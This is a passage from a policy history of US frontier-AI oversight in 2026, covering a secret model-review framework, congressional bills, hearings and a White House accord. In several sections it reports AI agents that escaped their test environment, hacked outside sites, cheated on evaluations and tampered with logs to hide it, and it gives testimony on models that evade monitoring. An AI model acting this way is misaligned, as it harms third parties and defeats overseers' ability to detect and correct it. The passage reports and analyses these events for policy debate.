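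CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on July 9. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the talks said the release had been given a green light, but a White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models.

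That is probably correct as a matter of law, since OpenAI did not need a license under the June order. But the Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's best products in an afternoon and could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter, so a request from an official with that power was hard to refuse. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it a "backdoor" one.

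For about two weeks, review of GPT-5.6 amounted to approval. The best evidence is OpenAI's own account of clearing its customers with officials. The restriction on Anthropic's models was openly compulsory, but it came from export law, not the voluntary review. Two companies' experiences in one summer don't establish a general rule. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and such sharing can be voluntary in practice. All three cases also came before the framework was ready.

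### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its early-August deadline and chose not to publish it. The order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official said the White House was not going to "broadcast" documents just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

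On August 4 officials went through the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, so some later worked from memory. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the companies had not seen details before the meeting. Both reports could be true if the final text differed much from the draft.

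Outsiders know about the framework from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the text does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

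The framework does not cover open models. This fits the administration's policy of encouraging them and pleases companies that publish their models' weights. It is odd for a security measure, though, because developers cannot withdraw open models after release, so if early review is useful for any models, it should be useful for these.

The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One person familiar with the text summed up its definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

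### The case against secrecy

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers complained that a company that was not invited could not know how to qualify or what its larger rivals had been promised. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

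There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests and the threshold secret. A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Protect Democracy asked instead for the procedure, including who takes part, on what terms, how officials choose trusted partners, and which law allows it. Without those details, a company that officials reject has little basis for an appeal, and Congress cannot tell whether favoritism influenced the choice.

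Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. The government soon produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

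### Two proposals in the House

Congress could have settled the question of legal authority with legislation. On June 4, two days after Trump signed his order, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had helped lead the House task force in 2024, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It combined audits of frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state AI laws.

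The two halves were a bargain in which companies would accept outside scrutiny and in return deal with one set of rules. Auditors could also examine how a company works over time, which the June order does not cover, since it has the NSA test one model shortly before its release. Three years was also far shorter than the ten-year ban that the Senate had removed from the budget bill in 2025.

Safety groups, unions and House Democrats still objected. Any such bargain posed a problem for safety groups because California and New York already had laws on frontier developers, while a federal audit system would take time to build. If preemption started first, the public would have less protection in the meantime. Three years is also a long time for this technology. Three years before the draft appeared, senators were still questioning Altman about ChatGPT. Unions had reason to worry about other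 state laws, those on how employers use AI to hire, monitor and replace workers.

By early August Trahan was co-sponsoring another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would place oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), she argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to judge models' hacking abilities, but CAISI's work on GPT-5.6 suggests such an agency could run much of the testing itself. The sponsors revised the bill that fall.

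## September to December 2026: Congress responds to insiders' warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website lets developers store and share code. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

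The incident was a new kind of evidence for people who wanted the government to act. It involved Hugging Face, a real business outside OpenAI's control, whereas Anthropic had set its blackmail test at an invented company. The incident is still weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking skills at the time.

The federal government reacted quickly at first. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the incident and that House members had proposed two bills, one on shutting models down and one on independent security audits. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said at a hearing that the federal government and its national laboratories must take the lead in testing frontier models,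 according to a Senate Commerce Committee press release. Congress then left for its August recess. On September 4, Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) described lawmakers as busy with other things. That same day, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's models had also hijacked a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity by leaving, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Marks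 wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed, which was already known because Anthropic's chief executive had signed the extinction statement in 2023. But his post was harder to dismiss than an executive's warning, because he had lost money by speaking and employees who still depended on the company backed him. Their support is good evidence that some of Anthropic's researchers think a catastrophe is possible soon, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because colleagues who work together and see the same data don't form their views independently.

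Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender described the reaction to the resignation as a frenzy. The earlier break-in at Hugging Face had led to two bills, followed by little activity in August. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because lawmakers were about to return to Washington eight weeks before an election and disclosures about rogue agents had been accumulating all summer.

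Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had co-written the shutdown bill, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Some Democrats were unmoved. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who raised such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Policy specialists had warned advocates about this reaction in 2023. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better.

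Republican leaders resisted. Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, the country would lose the race to China. He wanted lawmakers to meet with AI executives instead. But three of those executives were already asking for more restraint than he was. On September 12, Dario Amodei had published an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed within hours.

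Congress had not agreed on a law. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself. The House also had only four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill on data centers.

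### A private briefing for senators

On September 14, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had already invited senators of both parties to a September 16 briefing on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, as Axios reported a week earlier.

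Three speakers had an hour on the program. Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark had been warning about AI for years. Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated the Hugging Face breach, so she could tell senators what the agents had already done. According to Stan, six research groups had said that week that the agents had passed messages through at least ten other undisclosed sites.

Sanders's panel included no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. This addressed the complaint that companies had used Schumer's 2023 forums to lobby the Senate in private. But the panel also included no skeptic like Andrew Ng, so senators who doubted the danger heard from no expert who shared their view.

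The meeting was private, so outsiders must rely on participants' accounts. According to Cirrone's *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026), Tegmark said afterwards that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, and he called for an "FDA for AI". Tegmark has campaigned for such rules for years and had an obvious reason to describe the briefing as a success. Sanders and Bannon, the right-wing media host, had both taken part in an AI conference that week.

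It is hard to trace any later bill to the briefing. Sanders unveiled a proposed ban on superintelligence a week afterward, but he had announced it on September 3, before Coxon resigned. The clearest sign of the Senate's limits came that same week, when it blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, to pass an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

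### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On September 30, Senator Josh Hawley held a public hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He held it in a Homeland Security subcommittee, even though the subcommittee's official subjects are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census.

Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined to appear. Senators wanted to ask about something Altman's products had done, whereas the 2023 hearing at which he was the star witness had dealt with what they might one day do. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) shows that senators relied mainly on outsiders for the facts.

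Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave the most detailed account. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

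The break-in gave some empirical support to the argument that humans could lose control of AI, which the Gladstone team had based mostly on theory in 2024. It doesn't settle the dispute, because cheating on a test is a short-term aim, very different from a stable goal that a system would pursue for months against human opposition. About 93 percent of the agents did not take part, though the figures don't show how many had the chance.

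### Kokotajlo's forecast

In his opening statement, Daniel Kokotajlo explained why he forecast a 50 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. He said that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both have begun training models to do the rest of the research process. If they succeeded, he expected swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He said people would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, depending on AI-generated explanations to know what was going on.

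He then gave three reasons to expect that developers would get worse at noticing misbehavior. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The written reasoning that researchers read to check on models is becoming harder to follow. Models skilled at hacking can also tamper with the records. He pointed out that the agents in the July incident had apparently gone through alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

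Kokotajlo presented the probability as a personal judgment, saying "I personally would guess". Writing code is also only part of research, and a model that codes well may still choose poor experiments. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave a similar estimate, saying that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Because the two men belong to the same small field, his agreement is weaker evidence than a skeptic's would have been. Hobbhahn did have direct evidence for the point about reasoning. When Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away models were from communicating in ways people could not interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and they had no reliable way to monitor it.

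Kokotajlo wanted companies to be much more open and to move computing power away from automating AI research. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that share to 10 percent, and the rest could go to customers and safety research. This limit would be easier to verify than a promise to be careful, although a company might relabel research as something else.

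### Who pays when an agent breaks in?

Hawley himself favored holding companies liable. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the subcommittee that victims could already try suing under state negligence and product liability law, and that laws against unfair or deceptive practices might also apply. Criminal law is harder to use, because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the act, and nobody had intended what happened in July. Ohm asked senators to consider strict liability when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. Under that rule, a company would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

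The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law, giving courts a chance to test existing law. The group sought no money, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. Ohm expected years of confusing case law unless Congress wrote a clearer rule.

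Strict liability gives a developer a reason to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, without requiring officials to decide which models are safe. It works less well as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay damages beyond what it is worth. Past that point, greater potential damage gives its owners no more reason to be careful. Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to a developer, and Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public.

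### A split over China that crossed party lines

Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who had cosponsored the 2022 law on global catastrophic risk, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States could fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, agreed that China would not pause. Gallego disagreed, doubting that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let rogue agents operate unchecked in an economy and society it controls so closely.

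Gallego's argument is persuasive about agents released to the Chinese public but weaker about research inside a Chinese laboratory or military program, where the government might accept more risk to gain an advantage. But Peters and Ernst also assumed, and could not show, that Beijing would refuse limits even if Washington offered to accept the same ones. No witness at the hearing claimed that the danger was exaggerated, so the senators argued more about China than about whether Kokotajlo was right.

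Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, described a more familiar danger, an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which the attacker used AI to rapidly try thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a cheap protection that does not depend on regulating AI models. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

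### The Commerce Committee's draft

The most important negotiations were in the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, was working on a catastrophic risk bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The senators published no text, but Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarizes the terms that aides and others described to Reuters.

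Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Cruz had criticized Biden's order, so discussing a power to block releases was a large concession for him. In return, he could gain the preemption of state laws that he had failed to win in 2025.

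Cruz described the target as biological and nuclear threats. He left out loss of control, the danger that had brought the subject back to the Senate. Romney's 2024 bill had also omitted it. The negotiators also had not settled who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. If companies tested their own models, the government would have to rely on evidence they had chosen when deciding whether to block a model.

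Gold (2026) reported on September 10 in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar were both saying that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election.

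That same day Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, and a single objection blocks such a request, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Senators often make these requests knowing that someone will object, to put the opponent on record. The objection shows that Cruz did not want the bill to pass that day without debate, but not how many senators would have voted for it.

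### A shutdown order or a ban

The bill that Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed in July is narrower. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to use that ability. Companies would also have to report incidents, and each violation could cost them up to $20 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

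The shutdown provision probably attracted members of both parties because it is hard to argue that a company should be unable to turn off its own product. But a shutdown order helps only after someone notices a problem, and in July OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice agents that were trying to hide what they had done. It also could not recall an open model. The reporting duty may therefore be the more useful half of the bill.

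Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the strictest bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compared these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

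They also quoted OpenAI's promise to halt development, and Anthropic's to pause, if their models became too capable for their safeguards. Employees at several companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

The bill's main weakness is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. By the usual definitions, a system that only matches people is general AI, not superintelligence. A prosecutor might argue that models already on sale meet this test, while a company could deny that any model ever would. A separate test, the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment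 of humanity, is closer to the danger that concerns the sponsors, but nobody can reliably measure that ability.

The pause would also have no fixed end, since it would last until a department that does not yet exist had written its rules. Under the bill, the government would have to seek international agreements, but American companies would have to stop before any other country had agreed to. Supporters can reply that waiting for an agreement would mean building what they want to ban. How convincing a senator finds this depends mostly on how likely the senator thinks disaster is, and in September few accepted the sponsors' estimate. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

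### Three bills in December

By early December, members of Congress had moved from making statements to drafting detailed legislation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

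| Proposal | Regulator | What it covers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce draft | Federal government, with testing roles in dispute | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Block release, subject to a court challenge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Dangerous models from leading developers | Order a shutdown or a slowdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New cabinet-level department | Superintelligence and advanced AI | Permanent ban on the former, approval before deployment for the latter |
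| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Advanced models, checked by independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Advanced models, checked by independent organizations | License required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Advanced models, tested by officials before internal or public use | Block release, and emergency orders to halt |

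Schiff's bill revives the licensing idea that Altman proposed in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the administration's existing practice into law. That would at least give companies a published procedure, which OpenAI lacked when it was seeking officials' approval for customers in June.

Trahan and Schiff would rely on independent organizations to evaluate models, while the SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside the companies. Independent organizations can hire faster and pay more than a government agency. But an evaluator chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Government testers avoid that conflict, but CAISI would have to recruit many more of them, and they could earn far more at the companies they were testing.

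The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three to address automated AI research directly. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the agency could effectively ban fully automated research. The limit on inputs resembles what Kokotajlo had asked for two months earlier, though this doesn't prove that the sponsors got it from him. The draft covers models used only inside a company, so it would also apply to agents like the unreleased OpenAI ones that escaped in July. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, much as Hawley wanted.

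The bill's biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028, and Kokotajlo thought research was as likely as not to be automated by then.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their laws on frontier developers. This was a sharp change from the Commerce Committee's draft, and from the June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which had paired audits with three years of preemption. Obernolte had co-led the original FRONTIER Act but had not joined the revised one, although Trahan said they were still talking. Giving up preemption may have made the bills better for safety groups but harder to pass, since Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of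 any of the three.

### A select committee and a new majority

In September Gallego had proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Such a panel could handle a subject now divided among committees that seldom cooperate. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong did not want to spend staff time learning about AI when a select committee could "do that work for me".

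Some members privately objected that a new panel might take subjects away from existing committees. Solender's sources still thought the proposal had wide support and a decent chance of success. The Center for American Progress later argued, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, for a committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research. Support from a think tank close to the Democratic Party suggests that the idea had spread beyond groups devoted to AI safety.

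The effect of an AI committee would depend largely on whether it could write bills. In 2007 House Democrats created a select committee on energy and global warming over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee. They gave it no power to send legislation to the floor. It held dozens of hearings, but the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came from Energy and Commerce. A similar AI committee could usefully educate members and question executives, but the existing committees would still have to settle the disputes over testing and preemption. Giving it legislative power would require a harder fight with the chairs of those committees, who would lose some of their own power.

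The choice will fall largely to the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised before the election to make AI a priority but had not decided on a select committee. Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cantwell, who wants the government to lead the testing of frontier models, would normally succeed Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Democrats will also decide which hearings to hold and when to issue subpoenas, which executives cannot decline as easily as invitations.

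The three December bills will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2025 Trump asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws, whereas the three bills would leave those laws in place. Even if one of them passed both chambers in 2027, he could refuse to sign it unless Congress added preemption.

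## September to December 2026: the White House accord and task force

On September 29, as Senate talks on a catastrophic risk bill stalled, President Trump hosted AI executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He sought a promise from their companies rather than legislation from Congress. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

Six companies signed the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who had testified at the Senate's 2016 hearing on AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models and rent out computing power to other developers, did not sign, though both had made the voluntary commitments of 2023.

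### Four layers of control

The accord asks developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned with its developers' goals, during training and after release. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and also asks companies to make sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the fixes.

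The July break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the design. The internal controls would include the barrier that should have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet and the logs that should have recorded their escape. The internal team would check the barrier before the experiment began, and an auditor might find that nobody was reading the logs. The board committee matters most when executives know about a problem and do nothing. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

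Trump's June order had addressed the risk that people might misuse AI models' hacking skills. In the accord, his administration also asked companies to guard against models that break into systems on their own. By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models they were testing reached external systems.

### No penalty and no enforcer

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord carries no penalty, and no agency is assigned to check compliance. Its text says only that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

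Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act against a company that deceives its customers. Criminal investigators would also struggle with a case like July's, in which no person intended the break-in.

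The accord is therefore no easier to enforce than the 2023 commitments, but it covers more of what has since gone wrong. The 2023 commitments dealt mostly with tests before release. The accord applies from training onward, so it covers unreleased models like the ones that escaped in July. It also involves auditors and directors, who might notice a broken promise. The accord is less open, because the reports it describes go to the board, while in 2023 the companies agreed to publish reports on what their systems could and could not do.

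Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Amodei had spent September urging companies to slow down, so he presumably expected stricter measures to follow. But David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. In a post quoted by Basu, he credited Trump with getting the companies to take responsibility for safety.

### A new name for AI

The order Trump signed the same day makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump also called on Congress to write the term into law. Until it does, existing statutes will keep the old term, because a president cannot amend an act of Congress.

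The new name makes the accord easy to misread. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explains that "super intelligence" in the accord's title refers broadly to AI. The signers promised nothing specific about machines that outperform the best humans. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban such machines, and their developers could go to prison for 20 years. If Congress passed that bill and also adopted Trump's term, federal law would use almost the same word for the banned machines and for ordinary chatbots.

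### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market (Combs 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helped launch the industry's super PACs. None of the four is an AI researcher, and none comes from the Commerce Department, even though it manages the government's reviews of new models.

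These officials have to settle a dispute inside the administration. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the model reviews. Michael and Sacks were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor said that people in Washington always have different views but that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win". He suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among several agencies, though he thought it was too early to know.

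The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day window that closes around February 12, 2027. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They plan to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

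### Reporting incidents

The task force took its first "action" before it had a charter. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported on October 13 that, according to a State Department spokesman, the task force acted because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that late notice, inadequate fixes and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

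The task force itself has no legal power to punish anyone, but Ferguson's commission can sue companies. The industry had also learned from the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic how quickly officials could use an existing law to take a product off the market.

Michael's job is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) and other problems. The administration's August framework had no process for public incident reports. Confidential reports to the government would only partly make up for that, because they would help officials respond but outside researchers and other companies could not learn from them.

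A reporting rule could have helped with the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI officials knew about well before the public did. It would not have sped up OpenAI's discovery of the July break-in, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The rule should add little work for companies, since California already requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, and New York will from January 1, 2027.

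### A report from the president's science advisers

At its October meeting, the task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three areas: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

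The first two areas mostly concern misuse, which the administration had been willing to discuss since 2025. The third is more surprising, and its wording is ambiguous. "Model control" could refer to whether people can correct or stop a highly capable system, the question that Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell took to the Senate in 2023. It could also refer to who may use a powerful model, which was the issue in the June letter to Anthropic. The word "accountability" suggests that the council will also consider who should be held responsible for the damage. The task force probably had the first meaning at least partly in mind, because it chose the topic the same week it was dealing with a model that had acted in a way Anthropic did not intend.

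If so, the question of losing control of AI has moved much closer to the president. Gladstone wrote its report for one bureau of the State Department, and RAND covered AI as one of six hazards in an assessment for emergency planners. The council will write for a task force that Trump set up to advise him on AI, though he does not have to adopt its conclusions.

The council consists mainly of presidential appointees from outside government. The January 2025 order that created it made its two chairs Trump's science adviser, now Michael Kratsios, and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then Sacks, who later opposed the draft June order. Members of such councils serve part-time and rely heavily on staff and invited experts, so the report's section on model control will depend a good deal on whether the council hears from people who have investigated rogue agents, such as those at METR. Federal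 law normally requires advisory councils to meet in public and open their records, and a judge applied that rule to the National Security Commission on AI in 2020. This could make the report easier to scrutinize than the August framework.

Gold gives no due date for the report. To influence the task force's advice, the council would have to finish by early February, less than four months after the request. Gladstone spent more than a year on its report. A report written so quickly is more likely to summarize existing research than to add to it. In early December, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* covered the task force's latest meeting but did not mention the council's report.

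### Auditors by December 31

At that meeting, on December 3, officials and the six companies, with SpaceX now representing its xAI division, agreed on dates that the accord's September text had lacked. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

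The White House announced the deadlines on its X account and said all six companies had accepted them. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the companies did not agree on a date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Under this schedule, an auditor could start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. The board committee might then review controls that had existed for only a few days. The task force's window ends twelve days after the January deadline, so its members will probably have to advise Trump on voluntary oversight before any audit has shown whether it works.

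Finding suitable auditors may also be hard. A large accounting firm can check whether employees follow a procedure but may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. METR and similar groups have that skill, but they are small, and even they have trouble getting access, as METR's brief visit to OpenAI showed.

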